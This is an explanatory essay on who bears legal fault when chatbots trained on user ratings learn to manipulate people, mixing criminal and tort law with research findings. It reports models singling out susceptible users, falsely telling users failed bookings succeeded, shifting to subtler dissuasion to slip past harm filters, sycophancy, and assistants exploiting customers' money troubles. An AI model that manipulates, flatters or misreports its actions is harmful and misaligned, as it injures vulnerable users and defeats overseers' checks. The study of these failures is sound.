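# Who is at fault when an AI system learns to manipulate people and nobody designed it to

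## What fault means and how companies come to have it

In law, being at fault for a harm, or culpable, means being to blame for it, not just having to pay for it. Courts usually find fault either in a state of mind, such as an intention to do harm, or in a failure to take care. Companies can also be at fault, but lawyers have long struggled to explain how, because a company has no mind in which to form an intention. Machine learning adds a newer difficulty. A company may train a chatbot to please its users, and the training may lead the chatbot to manipulate some of them. Manipulating people means influencing their choices in a way that bypasses or undermines their ability to decide for themselves. If a user is harmed as a result, everyone who worked on the chatbot can truthfully say that they did not intend it.

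Experiments suggest that AI systems can learn to manipulate people without anyone designing them to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, in settings where manipulation would sometimes win it. Without being instructed to, the models learned to manipulate the users who were easiest to sway, even when these made up only 2% of the total, and behaved properly with the rest.

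### The ladder of fault

Criminal lawyers call the mental element of an offence *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". An influential scheme for grading it comes from the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US states to adapt. The Code defines four kinds of culpability, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most culpable to least: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below all four and requires no fault.

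A person acts with purpose when causing the harm is their "conscious object", as when a roofer throws a tile at a neighbour to hit him.

A person causes harm knowingly if he is aware that it is practically certain to follow from what he does, even if he doesn't want it to. If the roofer tips a barrowload of tiles onto a crowded pavement to clear the roof quickly, he may hope that everyone gets out of the way, but he knows that someone won't. When the question is whether a person knew some fact, the Code also counts awareness of a high probability that the fact exists as knowledge, unless he actually believes that it doesn't. So someone who strongly suspects the truth can't always escape a finding of knowledge by declining to check.

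Recklessness is the conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Our roofer is now working above a quiet street. He has seen people walk past every few minutes and realizes he might hit one, but he keeps throwing. The Code also requires that ignoring the risk be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, so a small lapse is not enough.

A negligent person does not notice the risk but should have. The negligent roofer never thinks about the street, though any reasonable roofer would have looked down or put up a barrier. He differs from the reckless roofer only in being unaware of the risk, and awareness can be hard to prove or disprove. The Code requires a gross deviation here as well, so criminal negligence is much worse than the ordinary carelessness that supports a civil claim.

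Strict liability does not require fault. In many places, a driver with a faulty speedometer gets a speeding fine even if he honestly believed he was under the limit. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, gives the example of a person who keeps a wild animal and is liable if it hurts someone, even if the cage was sturdy.

Proof of a more culpable mental state also satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so a prosecutor who proves knowledge need not separately prove recklessness. If a statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness. It does not generally require that the person knew the conduct was illegal.

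The Code also applies its levels of fault separately to each material element of an offence, so a person can do something on purpose and be merely negligent about its result. An engineer who starts a training run does so purposely, but a court would still have to ask which level of fault, if any, the engineer had reached with respect to the manipulation that resulted.

### Punishment, damages and fines

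How far up the ladder an accuser must climb depends on what the accuser is asking for.

In a criminal case the state seeks punishment, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. They must usually prove at least recklessness, and for many serious offences, including fraud, they must prove knowledge or purpose. Legislators sometimes make negligence a crime. The *Model Penal Code* allows strict liability only for "violations", its most minor category, and for offences in other statutes whose drafters plainly meant to impose it.

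In a civil case an injured person asks for compensation, and need only show that their account is more likely true than not. Hilbert sets out a parallel scale for tort, the law of civil wrongs, which runs from intentional through reckless and negligent to strict liability. Most claims are for negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage. Recklessness and intent still matter, largely because they can increase what the defendant has to pay. In *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms*, a case about design features of social media, the jury awarded punitive damages on top of compensation and found that Meta and Google had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud".

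The role of fault is less clear in regulatory fines, which public authorities impose for breaking a rule. An authority can often establish the breach without proving anything about anyone's state of mind, and then consider fault when it sets the amount. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, works partly in this way. Article 99, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, includes "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors that bear on a fine. Legal regimes differ on whether a regulator must show at least negligence before it can impose any fine.

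The line between a fine and a punishment is not always clear either. When EU legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026 to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, they acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* that penalties for breaches might be "of a criminal nature". They reminded member states that nobody should face both such a penalty and a criminal conviction for the same conduct.

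### Whose thoughts count as the company's

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness are states of mind. Most crimes require both a guilty act and a guilty mind, and Diamantis (2016) observes in *Corporate Criminal Minds* that a company has no body or mind of its own. Edward Thurlow, an eighteenth-century Lord Chancellor, complained that corporations have "neither bodies to be punished, nor souls to be condemned" and so do as they like. For a long time lawyers concluded that a company could not commit a crime.

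Courts gave up that position in stages. Around the time of the Civil War, American judges began to make companies pay compensation for their employees' wrongs. According to Diamantis, they justified this by public policy and convenience more than by any theory of what a company is. Criminal liability came later, first for failures to act and then for offences with no mental element. Prosecutors began regularly charging companies with crimes that require a guilty mind only in the early twentieth century. European courts did not follow until recent decades.

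To convict a company of such a crime, a court needs a rule of attribution, which determines whose acts and thoughts count as the company's. American courts use *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), under which a company is liable for wrongs that its employees, even quite junior ones, commit within their job and at least partly for its benefit. Connor Elliott's *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* recounts that the US Supreme Court approved this approach for crimes in 1909.

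English law has traditionally been much narrower. Under the identification doctrine, a company has a guilty mind only if a person who represents its "controlling mind and will" has one. The Law Commission, in *Corporate criminal liability*, says that in practice this means a small number of directors and senior managers. The barristers' chambers 2 Bedford Row traces the doctrine to a 1915 decision, though it adds that judges may create a special rule of attribution for a particular statute. Parliament has since broadened corporate liability. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, since 29 June 2026 an organisation also commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority.

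These rules all depend on finding one guilty person, and sometimes there isn't one. Diamantis gives the example of a ferry that capsized in 1987 after setting sail with its bow doors open, killing nearly 200 people. The operating company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but the court acquitted it of manslaughter because no single employee had been grossly negligent, as the charge required.

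Lawyers have proposed several ways around this. Under the theory of collective knowledge, a company knows the sum of what its employees know, even if no one employee knows it all. An American appeals court accepted a version of this in a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, but courts use the theory sparingly, Elliott reports. Under the legal scholar Elise Bant's theory of "systems intentionality", a company's systems of conduct, policies and practices make up its state of mind and are also evidence of it. Australian courts can already hear evidence about a company's culture as proof of its guilty mind. The Law Commission's *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* also considers creating offences of failing to prevent someone else's crime, which would not depend on the company's state of mind.

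Attribution is less of an obstacle when the law requires a lower degree of fault, or none. In a civil negligence claim, a judge can often compare what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done, and strict liability doesn't require even that comparison. Attribution can still be an obstacle in criminal law, however. In the ferry case, a charge based on gross negligence failed because there was no individual whose fault could be attributed to the company.

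### How a training objective differs from an instruction

When conventional software harms someone, investigators can look for the person who wrote the harmful part. Suppose a programmer writes an instruction to display a message meant to make users feel guilty whenever they try to close the chat. Because the instruction describes the behaviour, whoever wrote it knew what the program would do, and a court could decide that person's degree of fault without much trouble.

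Developers who use machine learning choose a training objective, which is a quantity for the training process to raise or lower, and supply data, rather than writing out the system's behaviour themselves. The process then repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the system to improve that quantity. Hilbert compares the older method to a recipe, and machine learning to naming a destination and leaving the machine to find the best route.

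For chatbots, an important part of the objective is often a reward signal, a score that the training process gives to the system's outputs. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company has the model write responses to a prompt, rates them according to the reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The company uses several signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and the weight it gives each one helps shape the resulting model. If flattering answers earn more approval than frank ones, and nothing else in the objective outweighs this, flattery becomes more common, even if the word "flattery" appears nowhere in the objective.

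Something close to this happened to OpenAI in April 2025. An update to its GPT-4o model added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept the model from being too agreeable. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions "in ways that were not intended". OpenAI began to withdraw the update four days after the release began.

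A shop owner who pays a salesman commission is a rough comparison. Unlike an owner who hands him a script, she chooses only what to reward, and he works out what to say. If he lies to customers, she can say that she never asked him to, but he knew he was lying, so a court can start with a guilty employee. A chatbot learns what to say through training, and it may be that no employee knew what that would be. People still chose the training objective, and Hilbert bases a whole account of responsibility on that choice. Lawyers can disagree about how far that choice makes up for the missing intention.

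The wording of one EU prohibition may avoid the problem. Article 5 of the AI Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, bans certain manipulative or exploitative AI practices that are likely to cause significant harm, where they operate "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour. On its face, that phrase appears to remove the need to prove a guilty mind.

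## How training produces manipulation that nobody designed

A chatbot can learn to manipulate people the same way it learns to be polite. If manipulative answers score well, training makes them more common, whether or not anyone at the company has noticed them.

### From a rating to a habit

Developers usually build a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate sample answers to sample requests. In the third stage, developers adjust it towards answers that people or automated judges prefer, often by reinforcement learning, the cycle of writing, scoring and updating described in the previous section.

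People can't score millions of answers, so developers often train a second system, called a reward model, to predict what a person would prefer. They show raters pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the reward model on their choices. A company with many users can also collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks for free.

The usual training objective fits on one line. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use it to study sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) For a given prompt x, training looks for the mix of answers, π, that makes this quantity as large as possible:

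average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, π₀ is the mix of answers the model gave before this stage, and KL measures how far the new mix has moved from π₀. The number β sets the strength of the training. When β is large, the penalty for moving away from the old behaviour is small and the score dominates.

The best possible mix has a simple form. Take the old probability of each answer, multiply it by e^(β × r), and divide by a number Z that makes the new probabilities add up to 1:

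π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y)) ÷ Z

Suppose a user asks whether to quit a job on impulse. Before this stage, the model gives a flattering answer 10% of the time and a frank one 90% of the time, and raters score the flattering answer one point higher. The flattering share rises to 23% with β at 1 and to 69% with β at 3.

The formula has no term for whether the answer helped the user. Developers hope that the score tracks the benefit, but other things also affect it. If we write the score as r = b + m, where b is the real benefit and m is everything else that moves a rating, then e^(β × r) equals e^(β × b) × e^(β × m). A point of m therefore boosts an answer exactly as much as a point of b, so training can favor an answer that is worse for the user if its m is high enough.

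Williams and colleagues give several reasons why m is rarely zero. People like to hear that they are right. They rate an answer before its consequences arrive, so a user may give a thumbs-up to advice to quit a job and regret quitting months later. They often can't see everything a chatbot did, so they may not know that a booking failed. A few users may reward harmful replies on purpose.

These flaws don't always lead to more flattery. Shapira and colleagues work out when they do, for prompts in which the user holds a false belief. Under light training, sycophancy grows if answers that endorse the belief score higher on average than answers that correct it. Under heavier training, extreme scores matter more, so a few flattering answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. If the model almost never endorses the false belief to begin with,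 training has little to amplify.

The formula also explains how a chatbot can come to exploit users' weaknesses. It applies separately to each prompt x, and x includes whatever the chatbot has learned about the user. If lonely users reward clinging replies and other users don't, the chatbot scores highest by clinging to lonely users and treating everyone else normally.

### Experiments with simulated and real raters

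Williams and colleagues saw this happen when they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, in four settings: therapy-style conversations, advice on risky choices, travel and event bookings, and political questions. A second language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and trained the model on both.

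Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent. When its booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had gone through. At first every simulated user gave feedback that the chatbot could exploit, but when the researchers cut that group to the 2% mentioned earlier, the chatbot singled them out. The effect showed little sign of fading at even smaller shares. It also persisted when the researchers stopped describing these users as gullible, so the model could identify them from other clues.

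Two obvious remedies did not work well. Mixing in ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which is harder to spot.

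The users were simulated, and some of the settings were artificial, such as a booking tool that failed every time. Williams and colleagues claim only that such behaviour can emerge in plausible conditions, and they do not estimate how often it does. Whether it counts as manipulation is also debatable, since some definitions require an intention.

A year later, El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for commercial and political success instead of approval. Two small models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social-media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, each with their own biography, chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the preferred versions, then tested it on 1,024 new items in each field.

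The models got somewhat better at winning, but in nine of ten comparisons they also produced more misleading or harmful content, despite instructions to stay truthful. One invented a silicone casing for a watch accessory whose description never mentioned silicone. El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation in one model's news posts, but the share of posts affected rose only from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's news posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% after training, while that model's rate of misrepresentation in sales rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Most of the output stayed clean, so a company could easily miss the change. When El and Zou showed real people pairs of sales pitches, the people chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, so the gains carried over to human buyers.

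The best evidence on how people's ratings shape a chatbot comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. They fine-tuned a Llama model on ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries had given to chatbot replies. Two years after the ratings, 530 of those people talked to four models without knowing which was which. Two were trained on the ratings, one on the whole pool and one with an adjustment for each person. On the opening reply, participants picked these two 28.5% and 31.8% of the time, respectively, compared with 22.0% for the unmodified model.

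An automated grader then compared the conversations on scales from 1 to 10. The models trained on ratings scored 0.50 higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, which means behaving like a friend rather than a tool. They also gave more specific answers. People's ratings help explain this. After Kirk and colleagues controlled for reply length, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with about 2.25 more points on a 100-point rating, and each extra point of specificity with 4.88 more. Participants rewarded specificity about twice as much as sycophancy, but they rewarded both, so training increased both.

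Kirk and colleagues measured mild changes and did not test whether anyone came to harm. The severe, targeted behaviour in the earlier work appeared with simulated users. The two findings are consistent, but none of these three studies shows a chatbot learning from real people to prey on the vulnerable ones.

### What the model already had

Alternatively, the chatbot may have copied bad habits from its training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to measure sycophancy after each training stage in three families of open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy it would show after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of data deserve more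 of the blame than users' preferences.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) examined 741 snapshots of 30 models taken during training. In each test they gave the model a moral question, wrote its first verdict for it, and then had a user push back without offering any new reason. Most models already tended to give way before the last stage of training, which raised or lowered that tendency on average. The last stage also largely determined which questions the finished model would give way on, so models from the same starting point could end up giving way on different ones.

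Pre-training and imitation give a model a general tendency to please, and later training can concentrate that tendency where it earns reward. This is expected because the formula can only make the model's existing behaviours more or less likely. But a model's starting behaviour doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Williams and colleagues began with a model that behaved almost entirely properly in most of their settings, and a few rounds of training were enough to change that.

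Researchers at Meta also question the idea that human raters simply prefer flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded the answers in three large sets of human preference data. Raters favoured the more agreeable answer only slightly, and often in cases where the user was right. This preference depended on whom the developers had asked and how. When a user made an unsound moral claim, voters on an open website favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while a panel recruited across five countries slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

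The developers' choices also mattered in the Meta study. Bhattacharjee and colleagues identified values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an automated judge favour flattery. When they trained a small model with judges that stressed those values, it wrongly agreed with users 2.95 percentage points more often than when the judges played them down. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of wrongful agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

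How a chatbot learned to manipulate people matters for blame because each route involves a different decision. If it copied the behaviour, the relevant decision was which text and sample answers to train it on. If it learned from ratings, somebody chose the raters, the questions and how much the ratings counted.

Social-media recommenders raise a similar problem. A recommender selects from posts that other people wrote, and its developers often train it to increase engagement, such as clicks or viewing time. Williams and colleagues point out that developers retrain recommenders on user feedback in much the same cycle, and that earlier research had found the same incentive to influence users. A company that maximizes viewing time can hardly mistake that measure for its users' welfare. A thumbs-up looks much more like a measure of quality, so a company can honestly believe that it is training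 its chatbot to be helpful. This difference shrinks if the company trains its chatbot on how long users stay. A chatbot also writes its own words, so it can fit them to one person's troubles.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update is the best-known case outside the laboratory. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), the shorter of its two accounts of the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

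OpenAI had reason to like the new signal from users' ratings, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. According to the company's longer account, from 2 May, its standard tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. However, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for some time and the company's published rules for model behavior discouraged it. Other researchers at the company were studying whether the chatbot mirrored its users and whether users came to depend on it emotionally, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

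OpenAI then had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' unease. The company wrote that it launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". Neither account names the person or committee that made the decision. The release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began withdrawing the release, which took about a day.

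OpenAI's explanation of the cause is tentative, saying only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. Other changes in the update included how the model used memory and newer data, and the company reported no experiment that separates their effects from that of the ratings. The accounts are better evidence of what the company knew than of what caused the shift. Some staff understood the general risk, some testers had a vague warning, and those who chose to release the model relied on figures that did not measure the problem. OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

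### Four situations

How much blame a company deserves depends largely on what its people wanted, knew or could have found out. The same manipulative reply can come from any of four situations.

Manipulation is designed when someone wants it, or sets a goal and tells the chatbot to use people's weaknesses to reach it. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models in the role of a company's customer assistant with a hidden goal, such as persuading an airline passenger to accept a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. When a passenger mentioned that money was extremely tight, one assistant used that as a reason to take the voucher. Fourteen of the models pushed the company's goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. In *CogManip* (2026), models told to steer users or make them more dependent also tended to turn to emotional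 control. A business that writes such an instruction has at least chosen the goal, but in the basic version of Jiang and colleagues' test, the instruction did not mention the customer's weakness, and the model used it without being told to.

Manipulation is a **known by-product** when nobody wants it but somebody knows that it is happening, or is practically certain to happen, and carries on for the other benefits. OpenAI would have moved into this category if it had understood by that Sunday what the update was doing and left it running to keep users happy.

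Manipulation is a foreseeable by-product of training when nobody knows that the chatbot is manipulating people, but a careful developer would have seen the risk and checked for it. The GPT-4o release arguably fits this description, since staff had discussed sycophancy and nobody tested for it. The case against a company that made the same mistake today would be much stronger, because OpenAI's accounts and the experiments are public.

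It is hard to find a good example of manipulation that arose as a by-product of training and that nobody could have foreseen. Williams and colleagues were surprised at how poorly filtering worked, and a company that had installed the same filter a few years earlier might truthfully have said that nobody could have predicted a chatbot that talks people out of making bookings. Hilbert would answer that the legal test should be whether the category of harm was foreseeable, rather than the exact output. Researchers had already warned that systems trained on approval have an incentive to influence the people who give it, so the category was foreseeable even if the chatbot's behavior with bookings wasn't. The more broadly one describes the harm, the fewer cases count as unforeseeable.

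What a company knows about a single chatbot can also change over time. The company may release it in reasonable ignorance, miss research that should have prompted a check, and then receive complaints that clearly show the manipulation. Each week it keeps the chatbot running after that is a new decision, made with more knowledge than it had at release.

### The companion-chatbot example

In a hypothetical case, a company develops and sells a companion chatbot that 1,000,000 people use for conversation and emotional support. Users can rate each conversation, and the company regularly retrains the chatbot to earn higher ratings. No employee has told the chatbot to manipulate anyone, and none wants it to.

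Some users are lonely and easily swayed, and they give high ratings when the chatbot makes them feel needed. Over several rounds of training, the chatbot learns to tell these users that it suffers when they leave and that their friends do not understand them. It treats other users normally. The susceptible users are 2% of the total, or 20,000 people. One in 1,000 of them, or 20 people, suffers serious harm, such as a breakdown after cutting off family and friends.

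Several groups inside the company each hold part of the story:

| Who | What they know | What they have not seen |
|---|---|---|
| The reward team, which sets up the training | Users' ratings feed the training | Any sign that the chatbot is manipulating people |
| The researchers | Training of this kind can exploit vulnerable users | Evidence about this particular chatbot, which they have not studied |
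| The support staff | Users and their relatives are complaining | How the training works |
| The executive who approves each release | More users are staying | The research and the complaints |

The numbers in the example are assumptions. The 2% matches the share of the smallest group in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, who chose that figure rather than measuring it in a real population. For comparison, Hilbert cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. The 20 people in the example are a far smaller share, 0.002% of users, but OpenAI's figure counts people who show signs of illness, not people the chatbot has harmed.

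Harm this rare is hard to detect by ordinary testing. If the company tries a new version on 10,000 typical users before release, about 200 will be susceptible and the expected number of serious injuries is 0.2, so there is roughly an 82% chance that the trial will contain none. Even a trial with 50,000 users would miss the problem more than a third of the time. The company would not notice the manipulation in its retention figures either. If the manipulation raised the share of susceptible users who stay from 60% to 90%, overall retention would rise by 0.6 percentage points, and the executive would probably take this for a small success.

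Searching for the manipulation directly would be much easier. The company could compare how the chatbot talks to isolated users with how it talks to everyone else, or read the complaints alongside the conversations that led to them. The researchers know enough to suggest the comparison, and the support staff have the complaints. The executive, who could order either check, has seen nothing that would prompt one.

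## Whether a training objective can supply the intention to manipulate

Nobody at the companion-chatbot company wants the chatbot to manipulate anyone. The company's lawyers can therefore argue that manipulation is deliberate by definition, so the chatbot did not manipulate the lonely users. Or they can accept that it did and deny that the company meant it to. Their opponents will answer that the company chose the training objective on purpose and that the manipulation followed from it.

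### Whether manipulation needs a manipulator

People call many different tactics manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who has given Tonya reasons but failed to change her mind. He might now make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgment, or let her know that he will sulk and withdraw his friendship. The chatbot's claims that it suffers when users leave, and that their friends don't understand them, would fit on that list. Philosophers usually distinguish such tactics from rational persuasion and from coercion, but they disagree about what the tactics have in common.

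One influential theory holds that manipulation is trickery. The philosopher Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, summarizes it as the view that a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are norms of belief, desire or emotion. A scammer who texts a woman and poses as her son knows that she should not believe the message, and tries to make her believe it. On this theory, manipulation requires somebody who has a view of how the victim should think and tries to lead the victim away from it. The reward team at the companion company has not tried to do this.

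There are good reasons to care about what the influencer intended. Robert Noggle, the theory's best-known defender, retells in *Manipulative Actions* a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Skinner's students supposedly agreed to pay attention only when he stepped towards the door, and before long he was lecturing from the hallway. Suppose instead that the students had no plan and paid more attention when he was near the door because they could hear him better there. The same rewards would still draw Skinner into the hallway, but it would be odd to say the class had manipulated him.

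Words are ambiguous in a similar way. Klenk (2024) points out in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* that "you promised to give it to me!" can be a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and that we can't tell which from the sentence alone. We also can't tell from the words alone whether a chatbot's "I missed you" is manipulative.

However, Klenk also has a counterexample to the trickery theory. Many website owners use A/B testing, in which software shows different designs to different visitors to find out which performs best. Some tools then install the winner automatically. The winner may be a "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription easy to start and hard to cancel. An owner who only wanted more sales and never looked at the page did not intend to trick anyone. The trickery theory therefore implies that nobody manipulated the customers, even though the roach motel is a textbook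 manipulative design.

The philosopher Marcia Baron's 2014 essay on the mens rea of manipulation keeps a mental element but requires less. According to *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), she holds that a manipulator must intend to achieve some aim and be reckless about how, but need not be aware of any intent to manipulate. A father who nags and sighs until his daughter visits could therefore be a manipulator even if he sincerely believes he is only telling her how he feels. Whether the website owner could be one too depends on what recklessness means. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s definition, the owner must at least have noticed that the software might pick a nasty design.

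Klenk's account requires even less. It counts influence as manipulative if it aims at some goal and the method was not chosen in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Klenk used to call this attitude carelessness but now calls it indifference, because manipulators often plan carefully and are careless only about whether their victims get good reasons. The scammer would happily use an honest message if it brought in as much money. The website owner is indifferent in the same way and so counts as manipulating customers. Klenk also allows a version that depends on a method's function, not on anyone's mental state. On this version, a "watch next" button is manipulative, whatever its designers thought, if its function is to keep people watching and not to tell them anything about what is worth watching.

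Klenk admits that this account might make all generative AI manipulative. Training on ratings selects the companion chatbot's cheerful good-morning message for the same reason that it selects its guilt trips, and neither is selected for revealing reasons to the user. Klenk suggests comparing what a system said with what it would have said if the aim had been to reveal reasons, and treating a gap as a warning sign. The gap is large for the guilt trip, but a greeting reveals no reasons at all, so it is hard to say what the comparison would show. A court would therefore need something besides indifference to separate the guilt trip from the greeting, and harm is the obvious candidate.

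### Four dimensions and a hard case

Carroll and colleagues describe four dimensions on which definitions of manipulation vary and look at how researchers might measure each, but they do not settle on a definition.

- An incentive exists if influencing people in some way raises the reward that a system receives in training.
- Intent, in their sense, exists if it makes sense to see the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
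- Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm is damage to the person, though researchers disagree about what to compare the person's situation with.

Their definition of intent does not require consciousness. It is meant to distinguish a system that reliably pursues an influence on people from one that produces it by chance. A system can have an incentive to manipulate but never do so because it had too little data or training to learn how. A system that tries out random behaviour may also manipulate someone once by accident.

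A recommender that makes its users more predictable is a good test case because it need not lie to anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman with varied tastes clicks on 40 of every 100 videos a recommender shows her. The recommender could instead fill the first 20 slots with one kind of angry political video. She clicks on only four of those, but her interests narrow, and she then clicks on 56 of the remaining 80, for a total of 60. A system that maximizes only the next click would never show her the angry videos, because she initially clicks on them 20% of the time and on ordinary videos 40% of the time. A system that maximizes total clicks has an incentive to narrow her tastes, even if nobody who chose that objective thought of it.

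To find out whether the recommender has intent in Carroll and colleagues' sense, researchers could retrain it on simulated users whose clicks do not rise when their tastes narrow. If it stops narrowing users' tastes, it was probably narrowing them to get clicks. Carroll and colleagues describe a related test, which treats a system as an agent if it would change its behaviour when its actions had different effects. The test is harder to run on a commercial recommender, since companies rarely give outsiders access to their systems. Researchers also have no agreed way to infer a system's goals from its internal workings.

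Harm is also hard to establish here. The woman has changed, but people change anyway, and a news service that changed nobody's beliefs would be useless. One approach is to compare her with the person she would have become without the recommender. Somebody must then decide whether "without" means a random feed, a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all. If her politics would have hardened anyway, the comparison might show little harm, but calling the harm little is also a political judgment.

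The theories give different answers for the recommender and for the companion chatbot:

| Theory | What manipulation requires | The recommender | The companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trickery | Someone who means to lead the victim astray | No | No |
| Baron | An aim, with recklessness about the means | Only if staff were reckless about how it won clicks | Doubtful, since those who knew of the risk did not approve the releases |
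| Klenk | An aim, pursued by means not chosen to reveal reasons | Yes | Yes, but perhaps its small talk as well |
| Carroll and colleagues | No fixed rule; four dimensions to weigh | Incentive and covertness; intent needs testing; harm is disputed | Incentive and harm; probably intent, since it singles out susceptible users; partly covert, since users hear the plea but don't know why they get it |

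Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, left intent out of their definition of manipulation for a practical reason. Researchers can often inspect a language model's objective function, so they can check whether a person's response benefited the model by that measure. Requiring this benefit excludes one-off errors and keeps manipulation that the objective rewards. Carroll and colleagues object that a model may also manipulate people because it has copied manipulative text from the internet. Someone who inspected only the objective would miss this cause, which is in the training data.

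The chapter *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* distinguishes manipulative behaviour, which is what a manipulator does, from manipulated behaviour, which is what a victim does. In its account, whether behaviour is manipulated depends on whether an injustice explains it, so technology can manipulate people even if nobody intended it to. On this view, the lonely users may well have been victims of manipulation, and their lawyers can prove that without showing that anyone intended it.

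Laws differ on whether manipulation must be intentional. Carroll and colleagues note that market manipulation, which covers trading that gives a false impression of supply and demand, requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. It is also unclear whether the word "purposefully" in the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires intent. A definition without intent defeats the lawyers' argument that there was no manipulation, but it does not show that the company is to blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that a system's "intent" does not relieve its designers of responsibility. But a court cannot simply attribute that intent to the designers, because it describes how the chatbot behaves, not what any of them had in mind.

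### Hilbert's chain of intentions

Hilbert, whose article appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026, looks for the intention in the people who made the system. The argument runs as follows:

1. People choose an objective before any machine-learning system begins to learn.
2. People make further deliberate choices about the training data, the setting in which the system runs, the prompts it receives and the response to signs of harm.
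3. An unbroken chain of human intentions therefore connects the objective to each output.
4. Each person in the chain is responsible in proportion to how specific their intention was about that output, and to what they knew or should have known.

Hilbert is right that people choose objectives. Even in "unsupervised learning", an engineer decides what the system should get better at. But we may learn very little from that choice about the resulting behaviour. No one at the companion company wrote a score for clinging to lonely people. Flattery is not part of the objective in next-word prediction or in imitating sample answers, yet most of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues measured arose in those stages. When developers train a reward model on people's ratings, they choose the procedure, but the raters' judgments determine what it rewards.

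Some important omissions were never decided on, which weakens the claim that people make deliberate choices at every stage. Hilbert counts a company's decision to leave out a safeguard as one of its intentional acts. That is fair if someone proposed the safeguard and someone else rejected it. At the companion company, nobody proposed comparing the chatbot's conversations with isolated users to its conversations with everyone else, so the executive who approved the release never decided against doing so. The difference between rejecting a safeguard and never considering it is roughly the difference between recklessness and negligence under the *Model Penal Code*.

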